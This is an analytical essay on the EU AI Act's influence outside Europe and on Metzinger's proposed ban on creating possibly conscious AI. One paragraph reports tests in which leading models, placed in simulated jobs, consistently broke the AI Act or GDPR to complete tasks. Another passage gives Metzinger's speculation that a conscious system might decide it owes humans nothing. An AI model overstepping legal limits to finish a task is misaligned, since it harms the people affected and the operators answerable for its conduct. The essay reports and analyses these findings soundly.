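The EU has also postponed the rules for many high-risk systems until December 2027, so a foreign government that copies them now adopts requirements that nobody has had to meet in Europe. Vietnam may apply its version first, because its law gives systems already in use until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. Supporters of a similar law elsewhere will find it harder to argue that the rules are workable when the EU has decided that its own companies need more time.

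The delay did not affect the bans, and the law that introduced it added two more. No country is known to have dropped a planned ban because of the delay. Kazakhstan's law was signed two days before the Commission proposed the delay and Vietnam's passed three weeks after, too soon to tell from either how legislators reacted. Brazil's bill had already stalled for domestic reasons.

### Is the Act's influence recovering?

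*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, argues that high fines and the value of the European market could still make the AI Act a global default. Its main evidence is that many companies based outside the EU mention the AI Act in their public disclosures. These mentions may reflect corporate interest, but they do not show whether parliaments are copying the bans.

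Kazakhstan and Vietnam have enacted bans since Bologa's count, and Kazakhstan's list is closer to Article 5 than any Bologa found. These bans are a better argument for recovery, but neither country is home to a leading AI developer, and their fines would not change such a developer's plans.

CEPA suggests that a scandal could also revive interest, because politicians would need a law quickly and the EU has one ready. The Grok affair was such a scandal, and several governments responded with their own measures against sexual deepfakes before the EU agreed on its ban.

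Brazil will be a more important test. If its lower house passes the Senate's list, a large democracy will have adopted most of the original bans, with fines high enough to concern international companies. The limits on police deserve the most attention, because Kazakhstan and Vietnam left them out and European governments fought harder to weaken them than any of the other bans.

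## How companies outside Europe have responded to the AI Act

Companies can follow the AI Act without waiting for their own parliaments to copy it. The usual evidence that they do comes from *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, which analyses what 2,972 companies around the world disclose about their use of AI. The Brussels Times article on a revival of the Brussels effect relied on the same data.

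Those data cover what companies say, but their product decisions suggest the opposite. When EU law has been an obstacle to an AI product, the best-documented response has been to withhold it from Europeans and leave it unchanged for everyone else.

### About 96 companies

Few companies cite the AI Act. Nearly half of those that do are based outside the EU, and press coverage led with that finding.

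| Group | Share of the group above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the sample | | 2,972 |
| Say they follow a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Name the AI Act as a framework they follow | 53% | 205 |
| Have their headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

The last percentage comes from Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, a Euronews article on the foundation's findings. Because all three percentages are rounded, the true number could be between about 90 and 102, or roughly 3% of the sample. *Responsible AI in practice* also gives 28.7% as the share of companies that follow a framework, but this looks like a mistake, because the accompanying text gives the share without one as nearly nine in ten and the sector figures fit only the lower number.

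Based on Hajdari's percentages, about 34 of the 96 companies are American, and most of those are in information technology. About 23 are European companies from outside the EU, mainly British, Swiss and Norwegian. About 27 are Asian, out of 1,279 Asian companies in the sample. The foundation fairly describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

That leaves about 109 companies in the EU that cite the Act, while the sample includes 676 from continental Europe. So most EU companies do not cite it either, even though it applies to any that provide or professionally use AI. Whether a company mentions a law is therefore a poor guide to whether the law binds it.

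### What a citation shows

A language model read the companies' annual reports, privacy policies and web pages, and recorded an answer only where the text was explicit. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. This method probably misses some companies that follow the Act without saying so, and it cannot detect companies that claim to follow it but do nothing, because nobody inspected what the companies did.

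The Act binds any company that sells AI systems in the EU, wherever it is based. Many of the 96 may therefore also have been required to follow it, and their citations may reflect what Greenleaf calls extraterritorial application, not voluntary adoption. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but a foreign headquarters doesn't establish that. A de facto Brussels effect would mean that companies also apply the Act to products that never reach Europe, and the foundation's published figures don't show whether they do.

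Companies that cite the Act look better organised than the rest. They tend to have an AI strategy and board oversight, and the non-EU companies among them do slightly better than the EU ones. Size may explain much of the difference, because large companies are nearly twice as likely as small ones to have an AI strategy, whether or not they mention the EU. There is less evidence that companies control the AI systems themselves. Across the whole sample, 40% of companies report board or committee oversight of AI, but only 12.4% have a policy that a human must oversee AI systems, and 2.7% keep a formal register of their AI models. A company without such a register would struggle to tell which of its systems the Act regulates.

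The foundation's findings concern strategy, oversight, workers, data and the environment, not the bans. A bank that names the AI Act as its framework is probably thinking of the rules on credit scoring, and may never have considered selling anything that Article 5 prohibits.

### Late and missing models

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI, gives much better evidence of what companies have done. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies made 11% of these releases later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all in the EU. The equivalent figure for the UK was 7%.

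GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law's limits on training models with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them. This offers the Act's supporters limited reassurance, because its rules on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

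The UK has neither the AI Act nor the EU's competition rules for large platforms, but its data protection law is very similar to the EU's. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays than the UK because EU regulators enforced data protection law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, companies were reacting to the regulators' behaviour as much as to the text of the law.

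Meta had the highest rate, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. According to the French news site ActuIA, Meta held back its multimodal Llama 3 models, which handle images as well as text, because of the combined burden of competition law, data protection law and the AI Act. The AI Act is the least likely of the three to have been the direct cause, because in 2024 it did not yet impose any duties on such models. Data protection law is a better explanation, as GovAI found that models for images, audio and video faced more obstacles than text models. Because Meta publishes its Llama models for download, it could not exclude European users just by blocking them from a website. Instead, the Llama 3.2 licence denied rights to people and companies based in the EU, but let them use products that others had built with the models.

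In 2024, Anthropic released the web app for Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, to Europeans 71 days after Americans. The delay affected only the consumer service, since European software developers could build on the model from the first day. Anthropic did not have to change the model.

Such gaps have become rarer. GovAI found no publicly released model that any of the four companies delayed or withheld in the EU in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this is because the companies have become more commercial, which gives them more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators have made the rules clearer.

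### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

Apple's dispute with the Commission is about a phone feature, so it falls outside GovAI's count. Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that its new AI assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to give rival services access to their systems. The DMA's duties cover Apple's phone and tablet software but not its computers, and Apple said that EU customers would get the assistant on their Macs.

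This was the second such delay. Apple released its first set of AI features in October 2024 but did not bring them to EU iPhones until April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

Apple and the Commission disagree about who is responsible. Apple says that regulators rejected every solution it proposed for supporting other assistants safely. The Commission replied that the DMA does not prohibit the launch, according to Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, said Apple was "simply unable" to find a way of letting rivals in that met EU privacy and security standards. Both accounts can be accurate, because the law allows the assistant on a condition that Apple has not met.

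Companies have an interest in blaming the EU for a missing product, especially one that customers want, and GovAI had to infer causes from public sources. But there is no dispute about where the products are unavailable. Apple did not open its assistant to rivals worldwide in order to launch it in Europe.

### Training summaries that anyone can read

The AI Act has had at least one effect outside the EU. Since August 2025, it has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A company could hide the summary from readers outside Europe, but it would gain very little by doing so. An American novelist who wants to know what kinds of text went into a model can now read its summary.

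The summaries vary in quality. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found that many left out required information. Google published one summary for a whole family of models, including models it had trained differently, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones. The blogger Maynard points out that the summaries for a small open model and one of the most advanced systems can list the same size band for training text, because the top band has no upper limit.

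Maynard's comparison also includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for such models. Meta still had to publish a summary, because the Act itself requires one.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Meta refused to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this is less burdensome and more certain than proving compliance some other way.

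Kroet (2025) counted 26 early signatories to the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, including all six of those companies and Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

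The signatures do not show that companies adopted European rules voluntarily. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing companies to sign. The underlying duties bind Meta as much as Google.

### Whether signatories follow the code everywhere

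In August 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* forecast that large American companies would stay in the EU and generally comply with the Act even in their American operations. They have stayed, but their compliance in America is much harder to check. The Commission records which companies have signed the code, but not whether they follow it for models they sell only outside the EU.

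Some of the commitments would be difficult to limit to Europe. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe has also tested what it sells to Americans, because it is the same model. Protection against theft also has to extend beyond Europe, since a copy stolen from a data centre in Texas is as useful to the thief as one stolen in Ireland. Other safeguards, such as filters on users' questions and the model's answers, are separate from the model, so a company can set them differently for each country.

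Outsiders can verify little of this. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk also reports that several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

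The signatories' models may also not fully comply with EU law inside Europe. The Aithos Research Foundation ran more than 3,000 tests on 12 leading models, placing them in simulated jobs where finishing the task could mean breaking the AI Act or the GDPR (the method is described in Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps under the EU AI Act*). *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows* (Chandler, 2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, all of which have signed the code, consistently broke the law. The tests do not prove that these companies violated the code, which does not cover how a model behaves in every office task, but a company is unlikely to spread European standards abroad through a model that does not meet them.

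### Why training rules are harder to confine

A feature is usually software around a model, and the company's servers can check a user's country before running it. This allowed xAI to promise to block certain sexual images only where they were illegal. Training, by contrast, sets the model's internal numbers, which every later version inherits. Training two versions differently therefore creates the costly kind of split that Siegmann and Anderljung call early forking.

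The Act's copyright rules can affect models used outside Europe. The Act requires providers to have a policy for respecting authors who have opted out of having their work used for training, and its recitals say this should apply wherever the training takes place. Suppose a French newspaper opts out and a developer in California leaves its articles out of the training data. The resulting model lacks those articles for users everywhere. Restoring them for users outside Europe would take more training and a second model, and would add only a few newspapers.

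Training rules will not necessarily spread, because a company can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with multimodal Llama. The companies that signed the code chose to comply, at least for the models they sell in Europe, but this mostly required them to document, test and protect their models. Nobody yet knows how they would respond to an EU rule that made a model noticeably worse or much more expensive to train.

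Most of the bans in Article 5 concern what a system does, so companies can usually comply by changing features. Even the 2026 ban on sexual deepfakes, which a provider could meet by changing its training data, allows filters instead, and a company that wants to keep the function outside the EU will choose those.

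## Could Article 5 ban the creation of possibly conscious AI?

The ten bans in Article 5 all protect people from AI systems. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a ban to protect the AI systems themselves. He fears that developers will build conscious machines, meaning machines that have experiences such as pain or fear, and that these machines will suffer. The EU's legislators could add such a ban to Article 5, but they would also have to change other parts of the AI Act, and they would struggle to define what they were banning.

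### The argument for a moratorium

Metzinger's *Artificial Suffering* (2021) calls for a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" artificial consciousness, which he calls synthetic phenomenology.

Metzinger holds that any being that can suffer matters morally, and that nobody should risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons. Artificial consciousness could cause such an increase, because conscious machines might one day far outnumber humans, especially if they were software that developers could copy. The harm might also be impossible to undo. Scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate how likely this is. Metzinger considers it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. He also thinks preventing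 suffering matters more than creating happiness, so the prospect of happy machines would not change his conclusion.

The step from "incalculable" to "unethical" is the weakest, because a risk that nobody can calculate may still be tiny. Metzinger (2025) argues more convincingly in *Applied ethics* that people should take account of any risk above some minimum probability. He cites the philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who put that minimum well below 0.1% and the chance that some AI systems will be conscious by 2030 well above it. This argument needs only a rough lower limit for the probability, but without an accepted theory of consciousness, even that is a matter of judgment. A chance of that order also more easily justifies precautions than a ban lasting decades.

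Metzinger does not claim that every conscious machine would suffer. He sets out four conditions, all of them necessary:

- the system is conscious;
- it has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences its states as its own;
- some of those states are negative, for example because its preferences are frustrated;
- it cannot recognise the model as a model, so it cannot distance itself from the negative states.

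If engineers could reliably prevent any one of these, they could build a conscious system that did not suffer. Metzinger suggests building a system that identifies only with awareness itself, not with a self that has wishes and can lose things. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a machine could have the useful functions of pain without the suffering. Developers may not want to prevent suffering, either. Metzinger warns that it could become commercially attractive if it gave AI systems a motive to learn faster.

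He treats 2050 as a provisional end date. He wants governments to fund research on artificial suffering during the moratorium, and would shorten, extend or refine the moratorium based on the results.

### What Metzinger asks of the EU

Metzinger presented a charter for AI in a lecture at the European Parliament on 19 October 2017. The expanded version, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, makes 15 recommendations. One is that the EU ban research on its territory that aims to create synthetic phenomenology or risks doing so, and seek international agreements on similar bans. Others are that the EU fund research on consciousness and on the ethics of conscious machines.

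The charter's ban is broader than the 2021 paper's moratorium because it leaves out "knowingly". If a laboratory created a conscious system without suspecting that it could, it would breach the ban but not the moratorium.

Metzinger writes in the charter that it would not be intellectually honest to assume that most of his goals, especially goals such as this ban, can be achieved in a realistic time. He expects industry lobbyists and undemocratic governments to block serious global rules, and research to move to countries with lower standards. By 2021 he had also lost confidence in the EU, and thought that scientists would have to find a solution themselves before political institutions could deal with the problem.

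### Artificial consciousness in the 2019 guidelines

His pessimism came partly from experience. From 2018 to 2020 Metzinger was one of 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed to write ethics guidelines. The group's first draft, *AI HLEG Draft Ethics Guidelines* (December 2018), discussed artificial consciousness under "potential longer-term concerns". It described the probability as perhaps very low and the potential harm as very high. In a footnote, the group called the development of artificial consciousness "highly problematic from an ethical, legal, and political perspective", because it could cause large amounts of suffering and because some systems might need rights. The group also noted there that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had already declared that they were trying to build it.

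The draft recommended that people keep such risks in mind and invest in understanding them, but it did not propose a ban. Even so, a note at the top of the passage described it as "highly controversial" among the group's members and asked the public for comments. The consultation on the whole draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

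In March 2019, in slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger listed synthetic phenomenology among the issues that the guidelines had left unsolved (*AI at the service of society*, 2019). The final guidelines appeared on 8 April. The next day, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2019) wrote that none of the passages he and Metzinger had worked on together had made it into the final text.

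Metzinger later wrote that the group had "deliberately purged" artificial consciousness from the final documents, along with two other long-term risks, mainly because industry lobbyists saw the subject as a threat to their marketing. This slightly overstates what happened. The final guidelines dropped the warning about suffering, but a footnote still mentions artificial consciousness as a possible long-term concern, while adding that many people think such concerns are unrealistic. Lobbying may also not be the only reason, since Metzinger wrote that many members who cared about the common good did not see why the group should deal with such uncertain risks.

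The group had also asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that industry representatives pushed to remove the term from the document. Its examples of red lines include research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial recognition and AI systems that pass for human, but not artificial consciousness. Five years later the EU banned some forms of scoring and facial recognition in Article 5, so failure in the expert group did not permanently rule out a ban. But those practices already existed, and campaigners could point to people harmed by them.

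The European Commission's first review of Article 5 does not mention artificial consciousness. The review gives only examples of the suggestions the Commission rejected, so someone who responded to the consultation may have asked for a ban. If so, the Commission did not consider the idea important enough to discuss.

### Whether the proposal meets the review's conditions

The Commission wants any new ban to address a practice that undermines EU values or Charter rights, and to fill a gap left by other EU laws. Metzinger's proposal easily meets the second condition, because no EU law protects AI systems from suffering. The EU's law on animal experiments covers only live vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses.

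The condition about values is much harder to meet. The Charter protects human dignity and gives rights to people and, in some cases, companies. The founding values in the EU's treaties also concern human beings and their societies. On an ordinary reading, a suffering machine has no Charter rights to violate.

Supporters could argue instead that conscious machines would harm people. Metzinger thinks a conscious system that came to value its own dignity might conclude that it owed nothing to humans who did not respect it. Such a danger would engage the Charter's right to life. But an unconscious system that behaved the same way would pose the same danger, so the argument supports a ban on dangerous AI more than a ban on conscious AI.

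The Commission also says that Article 5 should deal with gaps that need "AI-specific market-based rules", and it excluded hypothetical harm from its analysis of incidents. Metzinger's ban concerns research more than trade, and all the harm is hypothetical so far, so the Commission would probably reject it under its present approach. Parliament and the Council could still adopt the ban if a suitable legislative proposal were open.

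### A market law and the laboratory

Most of Article 5 forbids selling, supplying or using a system. If a system can suffer, it may start suffering during training, months before anyone sells it. A ban on sales would therefore come too late for that system, although it might discourage companies from building the next one.

A ban on creation would require three changes to the Act. Legislators would have to add development to the activities that Article 5 forbids, as Kazakhstan and Vietnam did in their own laws. They would also have to widen the Act's scope. The amended scope provision, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not cover a laboratory that never releases its systems or puts them to use. Finally, they would have to make the ban apply despite the Act's exemptions for scientific research and testing before release, which would otherwise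 cover the work the ban was meant to stop.

A less drastic method, similar to the EU's ban on selling cosmetics that rely on new animal tests, would be to exclude an AI system from the market because of how its developer made it. This would leave the research exemptions unchanged and better suit a law that regulates the market, but it would not restrict universities and other laboratories with nothing to sell.

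### Would Article 114 carry the ban?

The European Union based the Digital Omnibus on Article 114, the internal market power behind most of the AI Act. A ban on selling conscious AI systems could probably use the same basis. A ban on research would need a link to trade. The obvious link would be a need to harmonise differing national laws, but no member state is known to have a law against conscious AI.

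The EU's 2010 directive on animals in scientific research is a better precedent for Metzinger's proposal than any of the bans in Article 5. The EU also adopted it under Article 114. It regulates experiments in universities as well as companies, including basic research that may never lead to a product. It requires laboratories to obtain permission for their projects, and generally forbids experiments that are likely to cause severe, lasting pain that nobody can relieve. Its main purpose is to protect the animals, but legislators could use Article 114 because differences between countries' rules on animal experiments affected trade in the products companies developed through those experiments.

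The directive shows that a market law can restrict research for the sake of non-human beings. It also suggests that supporters of a ban on conscious AI might begin by persuading a few countries to restrict such research, which would give the EU differing national laws to harmonise. The AI Act limits national rules on the development of AI, but it does not apply to pure research, so a country could probably ban pure research on conscious AI on its own.

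If Article 114 could not support the ban, the alternatives would be harder to use. The treaties let the EU support and coordinate research, but it must not stop member states from pursuing their own research policies, which makes a general ban difficult. Article 352 lets the EU act to achieve a treaty objective when no other article gives it the power, but every government in the Council must agree and Parliament must consent, so a single government could block the ban. No legal basis would cover national security work, which the treaties leave to member states.

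The EU could more easily stop funding attempts to create conscious AI than ban them. Its current funding programme, Horizon Europe, does not support work aimed at cloning humans for reproduction, and legislators could add artificial consciousness to the exclusions in a later programme. Laboratories with other funding could continue. Metzinger wants the EU to ban attempts to create artificial consciousness but fund research on consciousness, so rules that followed his proposal would have to distinguish carefully between the two.

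### What animal sentience could add

Article 13 of the same treaty describes animals as "sentient beings" and requires the EU and its member states to pay full regard to their welfare in several policy areas, including research and the internal market. This provision is the closest the treaties come to Metzinger's principle that the capacity to suffer is what matters morally.

An AI system is not an animal, so Article 13 does not protect it. The article also does not give the EU any power to pass laws, since it only sets out what the EU must consider when it uses powers it already has. Supporters of a ban could still argue by analogy that if the treaties protect animals because they are sentient, the EU has some reason to care about sentience elsewhere.

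The analogy with animal welfare would be most useful if a laboratory challenged the ban in court. The Charter protects scientific freedom, and the EU may restrict that freedom only for a legitimate aim, such as an objective of general interest. In a 2020 case about ritual slaughter, the Court of Justice accepted animal welfare as such an objective. To uphold a ban on conscious AI, the judges would have to extend that reasoning to beings that may not exist and that nobody can show are able to suffer. The judges tend to give legislators wide discretion when the science is uncertain, but they expect precautionary measures to rest on more than a purely hypothetical risk.

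### Two illustrative clauses

The wording of both clauses below is invented, to show what a ban might cover. The first depends on what the developer intends.

> **Illustration A.** No person shall develop, place on the market, put into service or use an AI system with the aim that the system have conscious experience. The exemptions for research and testing in Article 2 shall not apply to this prohibition.

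The second follows the 2026 safeguards test for image generators. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that this test covers "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcomes.

> **Illustration B.** No provider shall place on the market or put into service an AI system if conscious experience in that system is a reasonably foreseeable outcome of its design, training, architecture or capabilities, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent that outcome.

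| Case | Illustration A | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|
| A university announces that it is building a conscious robot | Covered | Not covered if the robot stays in research |
| A company gives an AI agent a detailed model of itself to improve its planning | Not covered, because consciousness is not the aim | Depends on which theory of consciousness the regulator accepts |
| A company sells a large language model that some experts think might be conscious | Not covered | Depends on how likely an outcome must be to count as foreseeable |
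| A chatbot tells lonely users that it has feelings | Not covered, unless the developer wanted it to have them | Probably not covered, since a claim to have feelings is poor evidence of them |
| A laboratory grows a network of human brain cells that learns to play a game | Doubtful, because the AI Act applies to machine-based systems | Doubtful for the same reason, and not covered if it stays in research |

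Illustration A is fairly clear because it requires no test for consciousness. An authority would need evidence of the developer's intent, such as grant applications, emails or public statements. The clause would mainly affect the few laboratories that openly pursue artificial consciousness, and even they could avoid it by saying they only want to build functions that resemble those of consciousness. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (Krzanowski, 2024) points out that many engineers already use the term synthetic phenomenology in this sense, without claiming that the machine has experiences. The clause would also miss consciousness that arises by accident in a commercial system, which could exist in far more copies than a university's robot.

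Illustration B covers accidents but gives companies and regulators little guidance. An inspector can check a suspect image generator by typing in a request and looking at the result. No comparable check exists for consciousness, which is why the clause leaves out the word "reproducible". The clause's scope depends on how probable an outcome must be to count as foreseeable. It might cover most advanced AI if a probability of 0.1% were enough, but nothing if the outcome had to be more likely than not. The safeguards are also unclear, because nobody knows which changes to a system would prevent consciousness. One option, based on Metzinger's conditions, is to avoid designs with a unified model of the self, but this would prevent consciousness only if his theory is right.

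The second clause also leaves out deployers, who often decide how many copies of a system run and for how long. If the system did suffer, those decisions could affect the total suffering more than the provider's design choices.

### Is the argument a category error?

Krzanowski thinks that the moratorium rests on a category error, the mistake of giving something a property that only a different kind of thing can have, as in "The number two is blue". In his reading, Metzinger assumes that artificial conscious systems would be equivalent to natural ones, with the same capacity to suffer, and then treats these imaginary systems as real. Krzanowski accepts such speculation in philosophy but not as a reason to stop research or industrial work.

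In making this objection, Krzanowski attributes to Metzinger the claim that any conscious system will suffer. Metzinger says that only some would, and describes designs that he thinks could not. The case for a moratorium requires only that suffering be possible. A conscious machine is also not obviously a contradiction in terms, as a blue number is. Some scientists think consciousness depends on biology, and others think it depends on how a system processes information. Either side could be wrong, but they disagree about how the world works, so defining the words can't settle the question.

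Krzanowski's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Metzinger can reply that a precaution has to come before the harm, and that the Charter prohibited human reproductive cloning before anyone had done it. But scientists had already cloned a sheep, so they had good reason to think the technique could work on people. There is no similar demonstration for artificial consciousness. This weakens the case for stopping a wide range of AI research more than the case for a narrow ban like Illustration A, which would hold back much less research if machine consciousness turned out to be impossible. Krzanowski is willing to accept Metzinger's proposal as a general warning against uncontrolled AI development.

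### The research that a ban would stop

A ban could also prevent scientists from learning whether the ban is necessary. Metzinger admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might produce the first case of it. He adds, crediting the philosopher Magnus Vinding, that a better understanding could help malicious people create suffering deliberately.

Much consciousness research could continue under a narrow ban. Scientists could still study humans and animals, compare theories and analyse existing AI systems, but they could not build a machine to see whether it became conscious. That is a real loss, though smaller than it seems, because without an accepted test for consciousness they would not know whether the experiment had succeeded.

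Banning research that "knowingly risks" consciousness would cause the larger problem. In 2021 this phrase might have seemed to apply only to a few specialised laboratories. Since then, researchers have published estimates of the chance that ordinary AI systems will become conscious, and a developer who has read them could hardly deny knowing about the risk. On a strict interpretation, the moratorium would then stop the development of many commercial models. It would also discourage companies from investigating whether their models might be conscious, because a company that did so would be in more legal danger than one that did not. Legislators could reduce this problem by judging companies on what they should have known, and by exempting research that assesses a system without making it more likely to be conscious.

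### Banning something that nobody can define

Metzinger acknowledges that there is no agreed theory of how to tell whether a system is conscious. This is a bigger problem for a legal ban than for a philosopher's recommendation of caution, because EU law requires rules with heavy penalties to be clear enough for people to know what they forbid. A company facing one of the Act's highest fines would have a strong complaint if the regulator couldn't explain how to comply.

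Legislators do not always need a test for the property they care about. The EU directive on animal experiments covers named groups of animals and does not require anyone to measure consciousness. The EU added cephalopods because scientists had found evidence that they can feel pain, and laboratories can easily tell whether an animal is a cephalopod. A ban on conscious AI could likewise list technical features that leading theories associate with consciousness, and experts could revise the list as the science changed.

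Such a list would work less well for AI. Engineers can change a system's architecture to escape a legal category while preserving most of what the system does, whereas an octopus cannot change its nervous system. The choice of features would also favour some theories of consciousness over others. The evidence about animals rests partly on behaviour and biology they share with humans, but a language model can describe pain convincingly because it has learned from human writing. A list could make the ban clear enough to enforce, but the ban could still miss conscious systems or cover ones that are not conscious.

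### A ban on AI that seems conscious

In 2025, Metzinger described a different danger as the most immediate one. He wrote that growing numbers of people may come to believe, without scientific evidence, that AI systems are conscious. He fears that this could damage their mental health and lead to new religious or populist movements. As one remedy, he suggests prohibiting language models from using the word "I", so that a chatbot would have to call itself "this model" or "this system".

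This proposal would fit the AI Act far better than the moratorium. It would protect people, who have Charter rights, and it would apply to products on the market. Inspectors could check compliance by talking to the chatbot. It would still be an odd addition to Article 5, because a chatbot saying "I" is not abusive in itself. The Act's transparency rules for chatbots would be a more natural place for it.

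It would also fail to protect a machine that really was conscious. A developer could build one, sell it in Europe and comply fully by training it to call itself "this system".

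## Would such an EU ban do the work of a global moratorium?

A ban meant to protect consumers succeeds if consumers in the region it covers are safe. If the EU keeps a manipulative toy out of its shops, European children get the full benefit even if the toy is sold elsewhere. Metzinger wants a moratorium on conscious AI to prevent the machines themselves from suffering, and a machine would suffer just as much outside the EU. The moratorium therefore fails if the work it prohibits continues on a large scale anywhere.

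How far an EU ban would fall short of a global moratorium depends on how the harm would arise. If every developer created suffering systems roughly in proportion to its computing power, stopping a twentieth of the activity would prevent about a twentieth of the suffering, which would be worthwhile. But once one laboratory had built and released a conscious system, others could copy it and run any number of instances, and the restraint of European laboratories would hardly affect the total. Metzinger's main fear is this kind of rapid copying, which he calls a suffering explosion.

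A moratorium also has to last long enough for scientists to understand artificial suffering better. Metzinger's provisional end date is 2050. If a ban in one region delays the first conscious machine by only a few weeks, scientists won't have time to make that progress.

### The leakage calculation

Suppose that the EU hosts a share s of the world's risky AI development, and that a fraction λ of it moves abroad when the EU bans it. The ban then removes s(1 − λ) of the world total. Companies outside the EU may also stop some of their work to keep European customers. If they stop a fraction f of everything that happens outside the EU, the full effect is:

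s(1 − λ) + (1 − s)f

Nobody measures risky AI development, so the share of AI computing capacity has to stand in for s. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has about 5% of the world's capacity in 2026, down from 6–7% in early 2025. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) reports that the United States has 17 times the EU's capacity, and the research group Epoch AI put the American share at about three quarters in May 2025. Together these two figures imply a similar share for the EU, about 4.4%.

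The EU's share of world capacity can change quickly. In the data behind the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), it rose from under 4% to almost 11% during 2020, when world capacity was still small. American companies have since built far more capacity than European ones.

Two other measures give a range for the EU's share. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, so the EU must have received less than that. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch's database of notable models, attributes nearly all training of the most advanced models to the United States and China, which puts the EU's share of that training close to zero. The table assumes 1%.

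| Measure | s | Removed if nothing moves | Removed if half moves | Removed if 90% moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Upper limit from chip imports | 18% | 18% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Training of the most advanced models | 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The values of λ are assumptions, but they matter less than they seem to, because if the EU has a 5% share, 95% of the world's activity continues even if none of the EU's moves elsewhere. Growth would soon replace whatever activity the ban stopped. If the world's activity doubled every year, it would recover from a 2.5% cut in about 13 days.

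The true λ for commercial work is probably high. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A company with data centres on several continents can run a training job in another country without moving any staff. Activity can also shift when a European developer gives up a product, because its customers may buy from an American competitor, which then has more money for training.

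Most of an EU ban's effect would therefore have to come from companies stopping the activity outside the EU (f). If the EU accounts for 5% of the activity (s) and half of that moves abroad, companies would have to stop 92% of the activity outside the EU to cut the world total by 90%.

### What European customers are worth

Europe matters more to AI companies as a market than as a place to train models, although the revenue figures are rougher. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate the EU's share of the world market at 15% or more, but their data are five years old. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned 29% of its 2024 revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which includes Britain and the Gulf states as well as the EU. It seems reasonable to assume that the leading American developers earn 15–20% of their revenue in the EU, though this is not a measured figure.

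Those developers earn most of the money in the industry. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If the EU's market gives it influence over commercial AI, that influence will mainly be over American companies.

A company would give up only a limited amount of profit to keep its European customers. Suppose it makes 15% of its profit in the EU and must either leave or comply everywhere. It gains by complying only if this costs less than 15% of its total profit, or about 18% of its profit outside the EU. If it makes 20% of its profit in the EU, these limits rise to 20% and 25%. The real limits are lower, because the compliant version may also earn less in Europe, and because selling two versions may be cheaper than either choice.

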